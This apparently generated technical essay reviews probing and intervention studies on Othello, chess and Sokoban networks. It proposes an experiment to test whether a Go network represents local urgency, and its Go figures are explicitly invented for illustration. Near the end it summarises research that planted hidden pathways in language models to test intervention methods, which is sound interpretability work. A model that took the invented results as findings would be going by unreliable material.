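Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same trained model and found that a linear probe could recover the board after all. The probe worked when they labelled each square as the current player's, the opponent's or empty, instead of black, white or empty. They could also edit the model's internal board by moving the activations along this probe's directions.

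To see why the labels matter, let $m$ be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for one that belongs to the opponent. Let $s$ be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc's colour, counting black as +1, is then

$$c = m\,s.$$

Suppose the model stores $m$ and $s$ along one direction each, and all four combinations are equally common. A linear probe that reads $m$ gets the colour right on Black's turns and wrong on White's, so it does no better than guessing. Adding $s$ to the probe doesn't help, because the colour has no correlation with whose turn it is. A nonlinear probe can multiply $m$ and $s$ to recover the colour every time.

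The wrong labels could make urgency look nonlinear in the same way. Suppose a researcher labels each position with an engine's score for Black after the best reply in the corner, minus its score for Black after the best move elsewhere. If answering is 6 points better than tenuki for the player to move, the label is +6 when that player is Black but −6 when it is White, because White's gain lowers Black's score. A network that stores the mover's urgency would hold the same value in both positions, and no linear probe could turn that value into labels with opposite signs.

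The definition of $U(R)$ avoids this problem because $V$ is always the score of the player to move. Scoring from that player's perspective is probably more natural for a Go network too, since AlphaGo Zero's input separates the mover's stones from the opponent's.

Changing the point of view wouldn't remove every source of nonlinearity, because urgency still depends on a maximum over the rest of the board. A network might also store a signed number for each group, positive when the mover could lose the group and negative when she could capture it. A local move can be urgent in either case, so urgency would depend on the size of the number rather than its sign, and a linear probe would miss it.

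Later work suggests that other models also learn an internal board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board, with very similar board features. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* describes linear board information even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Edits showed that the models use this information in certain layers and at certain game lengths. Editing urgency at a single layer, only in endgames, could therefore have no effect on a Go network that uses urgency in other layers or at other stages of the game.

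Othello-GPT, however, was not trained to prefer good moves. Nanda explains in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that a program generated the training games by picking uniformly among the legal moves. Changing a disc in the model's internal representation of the board is like adding a stone to a Go board. The experiments show that a model's predictions can follow an edited position, but a Go network could track every stone without computing urgency.

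### Future moves in a chess network

Choosing between a local reply and tenuki involves some judgement about what will happen next. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for this kind of judgement in a transformer version of Lc0, run without search. The network has 15 layers and keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. A move's logit depends only on the final activations at two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands (the target square). The researchers guessed that earlier layers might also store future moves on the squares where those moves start and land.

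They started with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best continuation. They discarded the puzzles that a weaker network could solve and those that Lc0 couldn't, which left about 22,500. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If each player's turn counts as one move, h4 is the target square of the third move.

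For each puzzle, they made a second board with one small change, such as an added or missing piece. They chose changes that strongly affected Lc0's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's. Such a change should mostly affect whatever Lc0 does better than the weaker network. They then patched activations from the altered board into Lc0's run on the original puzzle, one square and one layer at a time.

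In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log-odds of the winning first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Patching the most damaging of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's target, lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average, which would take 50% down to 37%. The altered square mattered most in early layers and the first move's target in late ones. Information about the puzzle therefore seems to reach the future move's square before the immediate move's square.

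One attention head in layer 12 appears to carry out the second of these steps. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 attention weights moves information from the third move's target to the first move's target. When Jenner and colleagues set just that weight to zero, the log-odds of the winning move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would lower a probability of 50% to about 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

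Other heads seem to help compute what the third move would achieve. The researchers identified 78 heads whose attention follows the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. If the third move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from passing on information from the move's target square, except back to the square the rook came from. They did the same for knights and bishops. In puzzles with longer solutions, this lowered the log-odds of the first move by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for the wrong kind of piece had little effect.

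They also trained a probe to name the third move's target square. It scores each candidate square $y$ by

$$(U\mathbf h_y)\cdot(V\mathbf h_{t_1}) + c,$$

where $\mathbf h_y$ holds the activations at that square, $\mathbf h_{t_1}$ holds those at the first move's target, and $U$, $V$ and $c$ are learned. After layer 12, the probe picked the right square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. The puzzles make this easier than it would be in ordinary play, because Lc0 had solved all of them and each had a single best line.

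This probe is bilinear because it multiplies activations from two squares. If the activations at the first move's target are fixed, the score is a weighted sum of the activations at $y$, but the weights change from position to position. The 92% result therefore doesn't show that a single direction represents "the third move lands here". Urgency could take a similar form in a network that compares each region with the best move elsewhere.

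The evidence that Lc0 uses future moves comes from patching and ablation, not from edits along the probe's directions. Like the patches to Leela Zero's ladder channel, these experiments show where necessary information is located. They don't show that writing a different third move into the activations would change the first move to match it. Jenner and colleagues also looked at only one line of play per puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares several lines, which a decision to tenuki would require.

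The square of the second move, the opponent's reply, was not unusually important, and Jenner and colleagues weren't sure why. The reply may have been too obvious, or hiding the opponent's best reply may not have made the winning move look any worse. If the second explanation is right, the result could differ in Go. Hiding the opponent's move that kills the corner would make tenuki look better than it is, so patching that point should raise the probability of playing elsewhere.

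### Knight forks and playing strength

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, September 2026) tested whether a chess network relies on the same layers when it plays at different strengths. The network, Maia-3, imitates human players and takes their Elo rating as an input. The rating is encoded as a blend of two learned vectors, one for weak players and one for strong players, so Litman could change the playing strength without changing the weights.

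He concentrated on forks that attack the king and queen with the same move. The opponent has to respond to the check, and the player then takes the queen. In Go terms, the check is sente. At 19 ratings from 700 to 2500, he removed each of the network's 128 attention heads in turn and recorded the change $\Delta z_{\ell h}$ in the fork's logit, where $\ell$ is the layer and $h$ the head. The average depth of the heads that matter is then

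$$\frac{\sum_{\ell,h}\ell\,|\Delta z_{\ell h}|}{\sum_{\ell,h}|\Delta z_{\ell h}|}.$$

If removing a head in layer 2 changes the logit by 0.6 and removing one in layer 6 changes it by 0.2, the average depth, weighted by effect, is 3. If the layer 6 head's effect grows to 0.6, the average rises to 4, even though the layer 2 head's effect hasn't changed.

The average depth of knight forks also rose between ratings of 700 and 2500, by 0.88 layers, compared with 0.52 to 0.55 for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. One head in an early layer had roughly the same effect across this range. Two deeper heads became four to eight times as important, and at 2500 they accounted for 30% of the total effect on knight forks. Their attention partly follows the knight's moves.

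Part of the shift is not specific to forks. In the full set of 500 knight-fork positions, the average depth rose by 0.85 layers for the fork and by 0.34 for the network's best other move. Even blunders came to depend on deeper heads as the rating rose, although the network gave them less probability. Litman takes this as evidence that the network's growing confidence in good moves does not fully explain the shift.

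Removing a head also removes everything else it carries, so the experiment doesn't show that the network has a separate concept of a fork. The main results come from one network with 23 million parameters, although Litman says early tests on a smaller and a larger version look similar. The results are still a reason for caution in Go. In a network like Wu's, which also takes the player's rank as an input, the part that favours tenuki at one rank might matter much less at another.

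### Plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a single-player puzzle in which the player walks around a small warehouse, pushing boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error. The network has three convolutional layers with memory and runs them three times before every step.

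Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each prediction is up, down, left, right or never. Probes given only the 32 activations at the square itself did far better than probes given the raw puzzle, and adding the eight surrounding squares barely helped. Together, the predictions for all the squares often trace a complete plan, with paths that connect the boxes to their targets.

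To test whether the network follows these plans, they built 200 puzzles for the player's steps and 200 for box pushes. Each puzzle has a short solution and a longer one, and the network normally takes the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and the vector for a direction at the start of the long one. When they edited the player's planned steps, the network solved the puzzle by the long route 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the layer. When they edited the planned box pushes, it did so 56% to 81% of the time.

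Random vectors of similar length also produced the long route in about 30% of the puzzles about steps and in 4% to 32% of those about boxes. The standard deviation between random vectors was as high as 38 percentage points, so some of them probably worked most of the time. An urgency edit that leads to more tenuki would also need to be compared with random vectors, preferably many of them.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a tougher test on the same type of network. They used standard hard puzzles instead of specially made ones, and adjusted the size of each edit to the position. For a probe with direction $\mathbf p$, they used

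$$\mathbf h' = \mathbf h + \frac{\mathbf p}{\lVert\mathbf p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha-\mathbf p\cdot\mathbf h).$$

This edit makes the smallest change that raises the probe's reading to a chosen level $\alpha$, and changes nothing if the reading is already that high. With a $\mathbf p$ of length 2, a reading of 10 and an $\alpha$ of 30, the edit adds $5\mathbf p$. The researchers also set the readings for the other possible answers to zero. They report that the simpler method of adding a fixed vector wasn't enough to change play in the hard puzzles.

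| Concept | F1 score of the probe | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the player will move | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the player will move next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target she will fill next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probes predicted the player's movements fairly well, but editing those predictions rarely changed the movements. A Go network could similarly represent urgency in a way that follows from its choice of move but has little effect on it.

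The low figure for the player's movements seems to contradict Bush and colleagues, whose edits to the same concept almost always worked. The difference may come from the puzzles, because Taufeeque and colleagues could also make the network commit to either path by editing the player's direction in a simple puzzle with two equally good paths. They think the network mainly follows its plan for the boxes and uses the player's direction as a secondary guide. The effect of editing a concept can therefore depend on how close the decision is. Editing urgency might change a Go network's move when answering and tenuki are nearly equal, but have no visible effect when a large group is about to die.

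Even edits to the boxes worked only about half the time on average. Many of the failures were edits that would have pushed a box into a position where it could no longer reach a target. To allow for this, the best-case figure counts a success if an edit to any of the other directions works without causing such a deadlock. Similarly, in Go, if no local reply can save the corner, raising its urgency may not produce a local move even in a network that normally uses urgency.

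The network also tended to return to a better plan once the editing stopped. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that this happened because they had changed only one square, and the activations elsewhere still contained the old plan. In a Go network, later layers might likewise recalculate the corner's urgency from the surrounding stones and undo an edit made at one point.

Both groups conclude that the network has a plan and uses it, but they differ on how it forms the plan. Bush and colleagues describe a process that resembles a search, working forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and they show examples in which the network drops an unworkable route. Taufeeque and colleagues also saw plans change, but they found no sign that the network assigns a value to each of several plans and picks the best. They have low confidence in this result because they might have probed for the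 wrong kind of value. Neither the chess nor the Sokoban experiments have found a comparison between alternatives, which urgency would require.

Some of the Sokoban findings may carry over to the residual networks common in Go. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a residual network without memory on the same puzzles, and a linear probe predicted its future box movements with an F1 score of 84.5%. Their main network also feeds the mean and maximum of its channels back to the whole board, much as KataGo's global pooling does.

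### Single channels and autoencoder features

Taufeeque and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on the Sokoban network and compared the features with its ordinary channels. These are the F1 scores for some concepts in the last layer:

| Concept | Best channel | Autoencoder feature |
|---|---:|---:|
| Target squares | 97.8% | 98.0% |
| Targets and boxes not yet matched | 92.8% | 90.7% |
| Targets with a box on them | 93.0% | 91.6% |
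| The player's next step is left | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| The player's next step is right | 91.7% | 85.8% |

For target squares, the two were about equal. In the other rows, the channel was better. One channel covered two of the concepts, with positive values for unmatched targets and boxes and negative values for completed targets. A linear probe on all the channels predicted steps left or right about as well as the best single channel. Wu's urgency channels are therefore worth testing directly before anyone trains an autoencoder on a Go network. But this Sokoban network has only 32 channels per layer, and a network with hundreds might spread a concept over many of them.

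These scores measure how well people can read the concepts, not how well they can use them to control play. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) compared linear probes and autoencoders as editing tools in the preprint *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, which has not been peer reviewed. They trained a 12-layer language model on the move lists of 94 million online chess games. Linear probes identified the piece on each square with up to 95% accuracy.

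For each edit, the researchers found the piece that the model was most likely to move and subtracted the probe's vector for that piece on that square, which should remove it from the model's internal board. They then added up the probability the model gave to all the moves that would be legal without that piece. In one example, they edited several squares to move two black pawns on the internal board so that White's pawn on e4 could no longer capture or advance. Before the edit, the model gave a capture by that pawn a probability of 75.8%. Afterwards, it gave almost no probability to moves by that pawn and 76% to a move by a different pawn.

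The preprint's summary gives success rates of 88% for linear probes and 41% for autoencoder-based edits, but these figures are the average probability of a legal move, not the share of edits that worked. The average was also 41.0% without any edit, because the model usually gives about 60% to its top move, which becomes illegal when the piece disappears, and most of the rest to moves that are still legal. The autoencoder edits raised the average only slightly, while the linear probes closed about four-fifths of the gap between 41% and 100%.

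The direction of the linear edits mattered, not just their size. The model's first choice stayed the same 98.75% of the time after the researchers added random vectors of the same length, but only 0.05% of the time after a probe edit.

Davis and colleagues made edits from autoencoder features in two ways. One trained a linear probe on the features and converted its weights back into a direction in the activations. The other took the difference between the average features with and without the piece. They attribute the poor results to the autoencoder's training, which rewards accurate reconstruction of the activations whether or not the features match chess concepts. Probes on the features also predicted the board state less accurately, reaching at most 88%.

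Autoencoder features may still be useful for editing despite this result, because both methods blended many features into one vector instead of switching an individual feature on or off. In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, interventions on features affected which moves the model predicted. A linear probe seems the better first choice when a researcher already has good labels.

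Probes read the board state most accurately in layers 7 and 8, but editing it worked best between layers 3 and 7. Davis and colleagues suggest that an early edit fails because the model hasn't computed the board state yet, and a late one fails because the model has already used it. If urgency is easiest to read near the end of a Go network, editing it there might be too late to affect the move.

The following table lists the main results for each system. "Linear" means that a linear probe could read the concept.

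| System | Concept | Linear? | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT | Black, white or empty | Poorly; a nonlinear probe worked | Change activations to alter the nonlinear probe's reading | Predicted moves followed the edited board |
| Othello-GPT | Mine, theirs or empty | Yes | Move activations along the linear probe's directions | Predicted moves followed the edited board |
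| Lc0 | Target square of the third move | Not shown; a bilinear probe was 92% accurate | Patch that square in layer 10 | Log-odds of the winning first move fell by 1.88 on average |
| Maia-3 | Knight forks | Not tested | Remove each attention head at 19 ratings | Average depth of the effects rose by 0.88 layers |
| Sokoban network, specially made puzzles | Player's steps | Yes | Add probe vectors | Long route in 90% to 99% of puzzles |
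| Sokoban network, specially made puzzles | Box pushes | Yes | Add probe vectors | Long route in 56% to 81% of puzzles |
| Sokoban network, hard puzzles | Player's steps | Yes | Raise the probe's reading to a set level | 7.1% of edits worked on average |
| Sokoban network, hard puzzles | Box pushes | Yes | Raise the probe's reading to a set level | 49.3% of edits worked on average |
| Chess language model | Piece on a square | Yes | Subtract the linear probe's vector | Legal moves had 88.8% of the probability, against 41.0% with no edit |
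| Chess language model | Piece on a square | Yes | Subtract a vector built from autoencoder features | Only slightly above 41.0% |

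## How to test whether a Go network represents and uses urgency

No published study appears to have combined probes and interventions to look for urgency in a Go network, although all the necessary methods exist. The experiment described here is a proposal for combining them, and its Go results are invented for illustration.

A convolutional KataGo network would be a good first subject because its pooling layers are an obvious place to intervene. It should run without search so that any judgement about tenuki comes from the network alone.

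### Labels and matched positions

The label should be continuous, because a yes-or-no label would treat losing half a point and losing a whole corner the same. The natural choice is urgency in points, $U(R)$, which an engine can estimate by searching inside and outside region $R$. The region could be every intersection within five steps of the opponent's last move, and the researcher should repeat the analysis with a smaller and a larger region.

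Some distant moves, such as ladder breakers, answer the local threat. The engine can detect them by playing the distant move and then letting the opponent carry out the threat. If the threat no longer gains anything, the position should stay out of the data.

The labels should come from searches by a stronger network than the one under study, or they will repeat that network's mistakes. Search results also vary between runs. If labels from two independent searches have a correlation of 0.9, even a perfect probe would predict either set with an $r^2$ of only about 0.9.

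In ordinary games, urgency is correlated with many other things, so the data also need matched pairs of boards. Chen and colleagues made each pair by changing the coordinate of one earlier move in a game record, so both boards had a complete, legal history. When one player was too far ahead, the researchers added identical moves to both boards, away from the fight, to bring the game closer to even.

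The same method can produce two kinds of board pair for urgency. In a liberty pair, the opponent has just attacked some stones. On one board the stones have one liberty and need saving, while on the other a stone is shifted so that they have two and their owner can play elsewhere. The researcher would keep a pair only if $U(R)$ is at least 4 points on the first board and at most −4 on the second.

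In a distant pair, the shifted stone is on the far side of the board, where its position determines whether a large group is in danger. Everything inside $R$, including the last move, is identical on both boards.

Combining the two changes gives sets of four boards. Suppose the opponent has just played in region B, which has a temperature of 3 or 9. Distant region A has a temperature of 6 or 12, and a third region has a temperature of 1. If the regions are independent, the urgency of B is twice its temperature minus twice A's:

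| | A at 6 | A at 12 |
|---|---:|---:|
| B at 3 | −6 | −18 |
| B at 9 | +6 | −6 |

A probe for urgency should give the same score to the two boards at −6, even though the local threat is much bigger on one of them. If the probe detected only the local threat, it would instead give the same score to both boards in the bottom row.

All positions from one game, along with their altered copies, must go together into either the training data or the test data. Positions a few moves apart share nearly all their stones, so a probe could otherwise do well on the test data by recognising games it was trained on.

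### Confounds

Distance from the last move is the most obvious confound, since KataGo's input marks recent moves. The matched pairs help because the last move is the same on both boards. The researcher can also reorder the moves in a game record to reach the same position with a different last move. If $R$ stays where it was, its urgency and the probe's score should both hardly change outside ko fights.

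Move number could also help a probe predict urgency, since moves generally get smaller as the game goes on. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in language models, where a state's place in a chain of reasoning could help a probe predict the label. One of its controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same place in the chain. For Go, the researcher could shuffle the urgency labels among positions from moves 101 to 110, then do the same for every other block of ten moves. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can learn how average urgency changes during a game but nothing about the urgency of individual positions. If it reaches an $r^2$ of 0.15 and a probe trained on the original labels reaches 0.60, move number doesn't explain most of the second probe's success.

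A probe, like Wu's pooled channels, might detect weak groups instead of urgency. The test set therefore needs weak groups that aren't worth saving, such as those in Chen and colleagues' 500 ignorable ataris. In each of these, the opponent's best reply was at least 4 steps from the threatened stones and from the move that would save them. The test set also needs large endgame moves with no weak group nearby. A probe for weakness would score the weak groups too high and the endgame moves too low.

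The hardest confound is the policy output, because it already determines the tenuki log-odds. A probe on the last layers could predict urgency just by reconstructing that output. The researcher should therefore first predict $U(R)$ from the tenuki log-odds alone, then see how much adding the activations improves the prediction. If $r^2$ rises from, say, 0.50 to 0.65, the activations contain information about urgency that the log-odds don't, although this could just be the values of individual moves. If $r^2$ doesn't rise, the network might still have computed urgency and used it to produce the log-odds. Finding urgency in an earlier layer, before the move scores are complete, would be more informative, but only an intervention can show whether the policy depends on it.

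### What to compare the probe with

The first probe should receive only the activations inside $R$, averaged over its points at one layer. The distant pairs are a strict test because the raw input inside $R$ is the same on both boards, so a probe on that input can't distinguish them. If a probe on the activations can, the network has brought information about the distant group into the region. A second probe should receive the activations from the rest of the board, since the network might store urgency there.

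The researcher should also train probes on the whole raw input and on an untrained copy of the network. Comparison with an untrained network was useful in Othello. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) recounts that nonlinear probes recovered over 98% of the board from the trained model but failed on a randomly initialised one.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to check how much a probe learns by memorising. They trained probes to predict the part of speech of each word from a language model's activations. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. These are the accuracies of three probes:

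| Probe | Real task | Control task | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The large nonlinear probe was not meaningfully better at the real task, but it could memorise far more. A nonlinear probe for urgency should therefore be small.

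A control for this kind of memorisation could assign a random number to each of the 361 points and use the number at the opponent's last move as the label. A probe could then succeed on new games only by working out where the last move was and memorising the numbers. Shuffling the urgency labels across all positions would not test for this memorisation, because nothing the control probe memorised would apply to new games, and it would score about zero on them.

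Full shuffling is still a useful check for mistakes such as the same game appearing in both training and test data. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) repeats the shuffle ten times and, for continuous labels, reports

$$1-\frac{\text{error on real labels}}{\text{error on shuffled labels}}.$$

If the average squared error is 12 on the real labels and 40 on the shuffled ones, the result is 0.7.

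A high score on a control task doesn't always mean the probe has memorised it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on a random part-of-speech task, and argues that the network's activations may make such a task easy. The same would probably happen in Go, where the input marks the last move. A small gap between scores on the real and control tasks would then be a reason to try a simpler probe, not to conclude that urgency is absent.

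The controls also affect which layer looks best. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer of a language model than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the gap between its accuracy on the real task and on the control task was 5.4 points larger on the second layer. A researcher choosing where to intervene should look at both the accuracy and this gap.

Finally, comparing the linear probe with the small nonlinear one would show whether the network represents urgency linearly. Scores of 0.60 for the linear probe and 0.62 for the nonlinear one would suggest that it does, while 0.15 and 0.60 would suggest that it doesn't. In the second case, the nonlinear probe itself may be comparing the regions.

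### Interventions

The most direct intervention is to steer the network along the probe's direction, $\mathbf w$. Adding $\delta\,\mathbf w/\lVert\mathbf w\rVert^2$ to the activations $\mathbf h$ at every intersection in $R$ raises the probe's estimate of urgency by exactly $\delta$ points, so researchers can set the size of the edit in points.

Suppose the network gives tenuki a probability of 30%, and lowering the reading by 8 points raises this to 60%. The change in log-odds is

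$$\log\frac{0.6}{0.4}-\log\frac{0.3}{0.7}\approx 0.41-(-0.85)\approx 1.25.$$

Random directions of the same length change the log-odds by only 0.1 on average, which would raise a probability of 30% to about 32%. The urgency edit has more than ten times that effect. Its change of 1.25 is far outside the range of 100 random directions if their effects have a standard deviation of 0.2, but not if the standard deviation is 1.

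The effect should also grow steadily with the size of the edit. Each further 2-point cut in the urgency reading, from 2 points up to 8, should raise the log-odds of tenuki by about 0.3, and raising the reading should make tenuki less likely. A sudden jump at the largest edit would look more like damage to the network. The researcher can also compare the size of the effect with differences between unedited positions. If positions 8 points apart in urgency normally differ by 1.5 in log-odds, an 8-point edit that shifts the log-odds by about 1.2 reproduces most of that difference.

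A test for urgency has to check whether an edit changes the move in the right direction, as well as how often. *Prism* (2026) describes a Go-playing agent that assigns each position to a concept before choosing its move. Changing the assigned concept changed the move 69.4% of the time. That rate shows that the concepts influence play, but it doesn't measure the direction of the change.

A successful edit should leave KataGo's ownership estimates for settled areas unchanged. If the estimate for a wall of safe stones drops from 0.98 to 0.60, where 1 means certain ownership, the edit has disturbed more than urgency. Estimates for contested points may change, since playing elsewhere makes the corner stones more likely to die.

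This check can be too easy to pass. An edit inside $R$ at the last layer couldn't affect ownership anywhere else, because KataGo predicts ownership point by point. The researcher should therefore also look at settled points inside $R$, and edit an earlier layer. Late edits are also a problem because the urgency direction might simply match the weights the policy head uses to score moves. The earliest layer where the probe clearly beats its controls would be a good first choice.

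To test whether the network needs the direction, the researcher can delete it from the activations, a method that *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls amnesic probing. A gentler version replaces the part along that direction with its average over many positions:

$$\tilde{\mathbf h}=\mathbf h-\frac{\mathbf w\cdot(\mathbf h-\bar{\mathbf h})}{\lVert\mathbf w\rVert^2}\,\mathbf w.$$

Every position then has the same reading. If the network relies on this direction, its tenuki log-odds should depend much less on the true urgency, but it should still rank distant moves sensibly against one another.

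Patching one region doesn't depend on a probe. In a distant pair, the researcher runs the network on the quiet board but replaces the activations inside $R$ with those from the board where the distant group is under attack. The local stones are identical on both boards, so the patch can transfer only information about the rest of the board. If the local reply becomes less likely, that information reached the corner and affected the choice. Du's ladder metric would express this change as a share of the change the real attack causes.

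*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) includes a similar test on a language model that chooses moves on a board, using 100 pairs of slightly different boards with different best moves. Patching layer 25 of 28 made the model choose the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without a patch and 12 with a patch from an unrelated board. Patching layers 13, 17 or 21 had no effect, so many layers are worth trying. For Go, a better control than an unrelated board would be a board with the same stones in $R$ and a distant change that doesn't affect the best move.

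Even a successful patch might transfer only a forecast of who will own the corner. To test this, the researcher could remove the direction that best predicts the corner's owner and repeat the patch.

The last intervention targets the pooled channels in the trunk and the policy head. The researcher can replace each channel's pooled values with their average over many positions, first one channel at a time and then in groups. Another test, for the distant pairs, is to copy the pooled values from the attacked board to the quiet one. If pooling carries urgency across the board, copying these values should make the local reply less likely. In a KataGo transformer, the equivalent would be blocking attention between $R$ and the distant group.

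### What each pattern of results would mean

| Probes | Interventions | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The linear probe beats its controls and works on unfamiliar kinds of threat | Edits shift tenuki steadily, and patching $R$ carries over the effect of a distant attack | One linear urgency variable, which the network uses |
| The linear probe beats its controls | Edits do no more than random directions, and patching $R$ does nothing | Readable but unused |
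| Only the small nonlinear probe beats its controls | Patching $R$ shifts tenuki, but linear edits don't | Used but nonlinear |
| Each kind of threat needs its own probe | Each probe's direction shifts tenuki only for its own kind of threat | Several local variables |
| Probes find the value of local moves, but a distant attack doesn't change what they read in $R$ | Patching $R$ between distant pairs does nothing, although the real attack makes tenuki more likely | No separate urgency variable; the softmax compares the moves |

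Real results would probably be less clear-cut. A direction might work in the endgame but not in the middlegame, or explain only a third of the effect of a distant attack. "Readable but unused" would also be the easiest result to get by mistake, because an intervention can fail even when the network uses urgency.

*The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of a chess-reasoning model, applies six increasingly severe interventions because the conclusion can depend on what is replaced and what replaces it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise recommends checking that patching restores a behaviour, that ablation destroys it, and that both effects hold on new examples.

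### When ablation underestimates a component

Removing part of a network may have little effect because other parts compensate. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the language model GPT-2 small, on a task where it must complete a sentence with the right one of two names. Three attention heads normally supply the name. The model's original margin in favour of the right name was 2.57, and removing all three heads changed it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads took over. Removing the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

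A Go network might keep playing elsewhere at the right times after the researcher removes its main urgency channels, because backup channels take over. Gong and colleagues address this problem by removing the main components first, then measuring how much more the others matter than before. In a Go network, the researcher could remove the urgency direction and then ablate each pooled channel again. A channel whose ablation had little effect before the removal but a large effect after it would be a backup.

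Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that components which seem to compensate for an ablation were already pushing against the main signal, rather than switching on as backups when something fails. Suppose a distant attack adds 2 to the tenuki log-odds through one channel, and a second channel responds to the first by subtracting 1, for a total of 1. Ablating the first channel also removes the second one's subtraction, so the log-odds fall by only 1, and the first channel looks half as important as it is.

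To tell these explanations apart, Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the main signal in small steps. A backup that switches on should do nothing until the signal falls below some level, whereas opposition that was always there should shrink in proportion to the signal. In four language models, 68 of the 81 components they tested responded roughly in proportion, though 16 of them reinforced the signal instead of opposing it. The responses were linear only within the normal range of activations, and the team had chosen components connected to words for true and false, so the proportions may not apply elsewhere. Still, the method is easy to adapt to a Go network. Reducing an urgency channel to 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% of its normal variation would be more informative than deleting it once.

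### When edits create unnatural activations

An edit can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions often produce activations that a network never has on real inputs, and that these activations can trigger calculations it doesn't normally perform.

Suppose a Go network uses one unit to detect a group in atari and another to detect a large endgame move, either of which can make a reply urgent. The average difference between urgent and non-urgent positions contains half of each unit's activation, and adding it to a quiet position creates a combination that no real board produces. In Grant and colleagues' simplest example, a small network with a similar structure, such an edit gave the expected answer in one of two cases only through a third unit. That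 unit was silent on every natural input, so the result did not show how the network normally decides.

An edit that seems harmless in some positions may also change the output in others. Grant and colleagues recommend testing interventions in many contexts and reporting how far the activations move from their natural range. A Go study would therefore repeat the urgency edit in openings, fights and endgames as well as on the matched boards.

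But checking that the edited activations look normal is not enough. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. These pathways did nothing on the ordinary test sentences, but edits could activate them. Liu and Chen then tried to identify which successful edits had worked through a planted pathway. On one of their two tasks, two standard measures of how far activations are from natural ones did worse than guessing in every model.

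A test further along the network worked better. Liu and Chen recorded the normal range of each later neuron when the model gave the same answer without an edit, then forced the neurons to stay within those ranges after an edit. If most of the effect disappeared, the edit had probably relied on unnatural activity. In the Go example, the researcher would record the ranges on real boards where the network prefers tenuki. The edit is poor evidence if holding the later channels within those ranges reduces the log-odds change from 1.25 to 0.2, but much more convincing if the change falls only to 1.1. The test was unreliable when every neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unnatural.

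Liu and Chen found little sign of the problem in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, where at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on neurons outside their normal range. But in an unmodified Qwen model, the share was about 30% for one task when they trained edits to change the answer but kept them away from the directions that normally carry it. In the models with planted pathways, edits trained to change the answer often acted through those pathways. The urgency direction should therefore come from a probe trained to predict $U(R)$, not from a search for the direction that most changes the network's moves.
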